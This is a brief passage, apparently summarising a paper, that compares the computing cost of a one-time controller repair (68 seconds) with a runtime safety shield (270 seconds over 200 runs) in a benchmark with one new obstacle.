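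The paper also compares the repair with a shield that checks and corrects actions during every run. In one benchmark with a single new obstacle, the repair took 68 seconds, while the shield used 270 seconds of computing time over 200 runs. At that rate, the shield uses less computing time than the repair only if the obstacle will be gone within about 50 runs.
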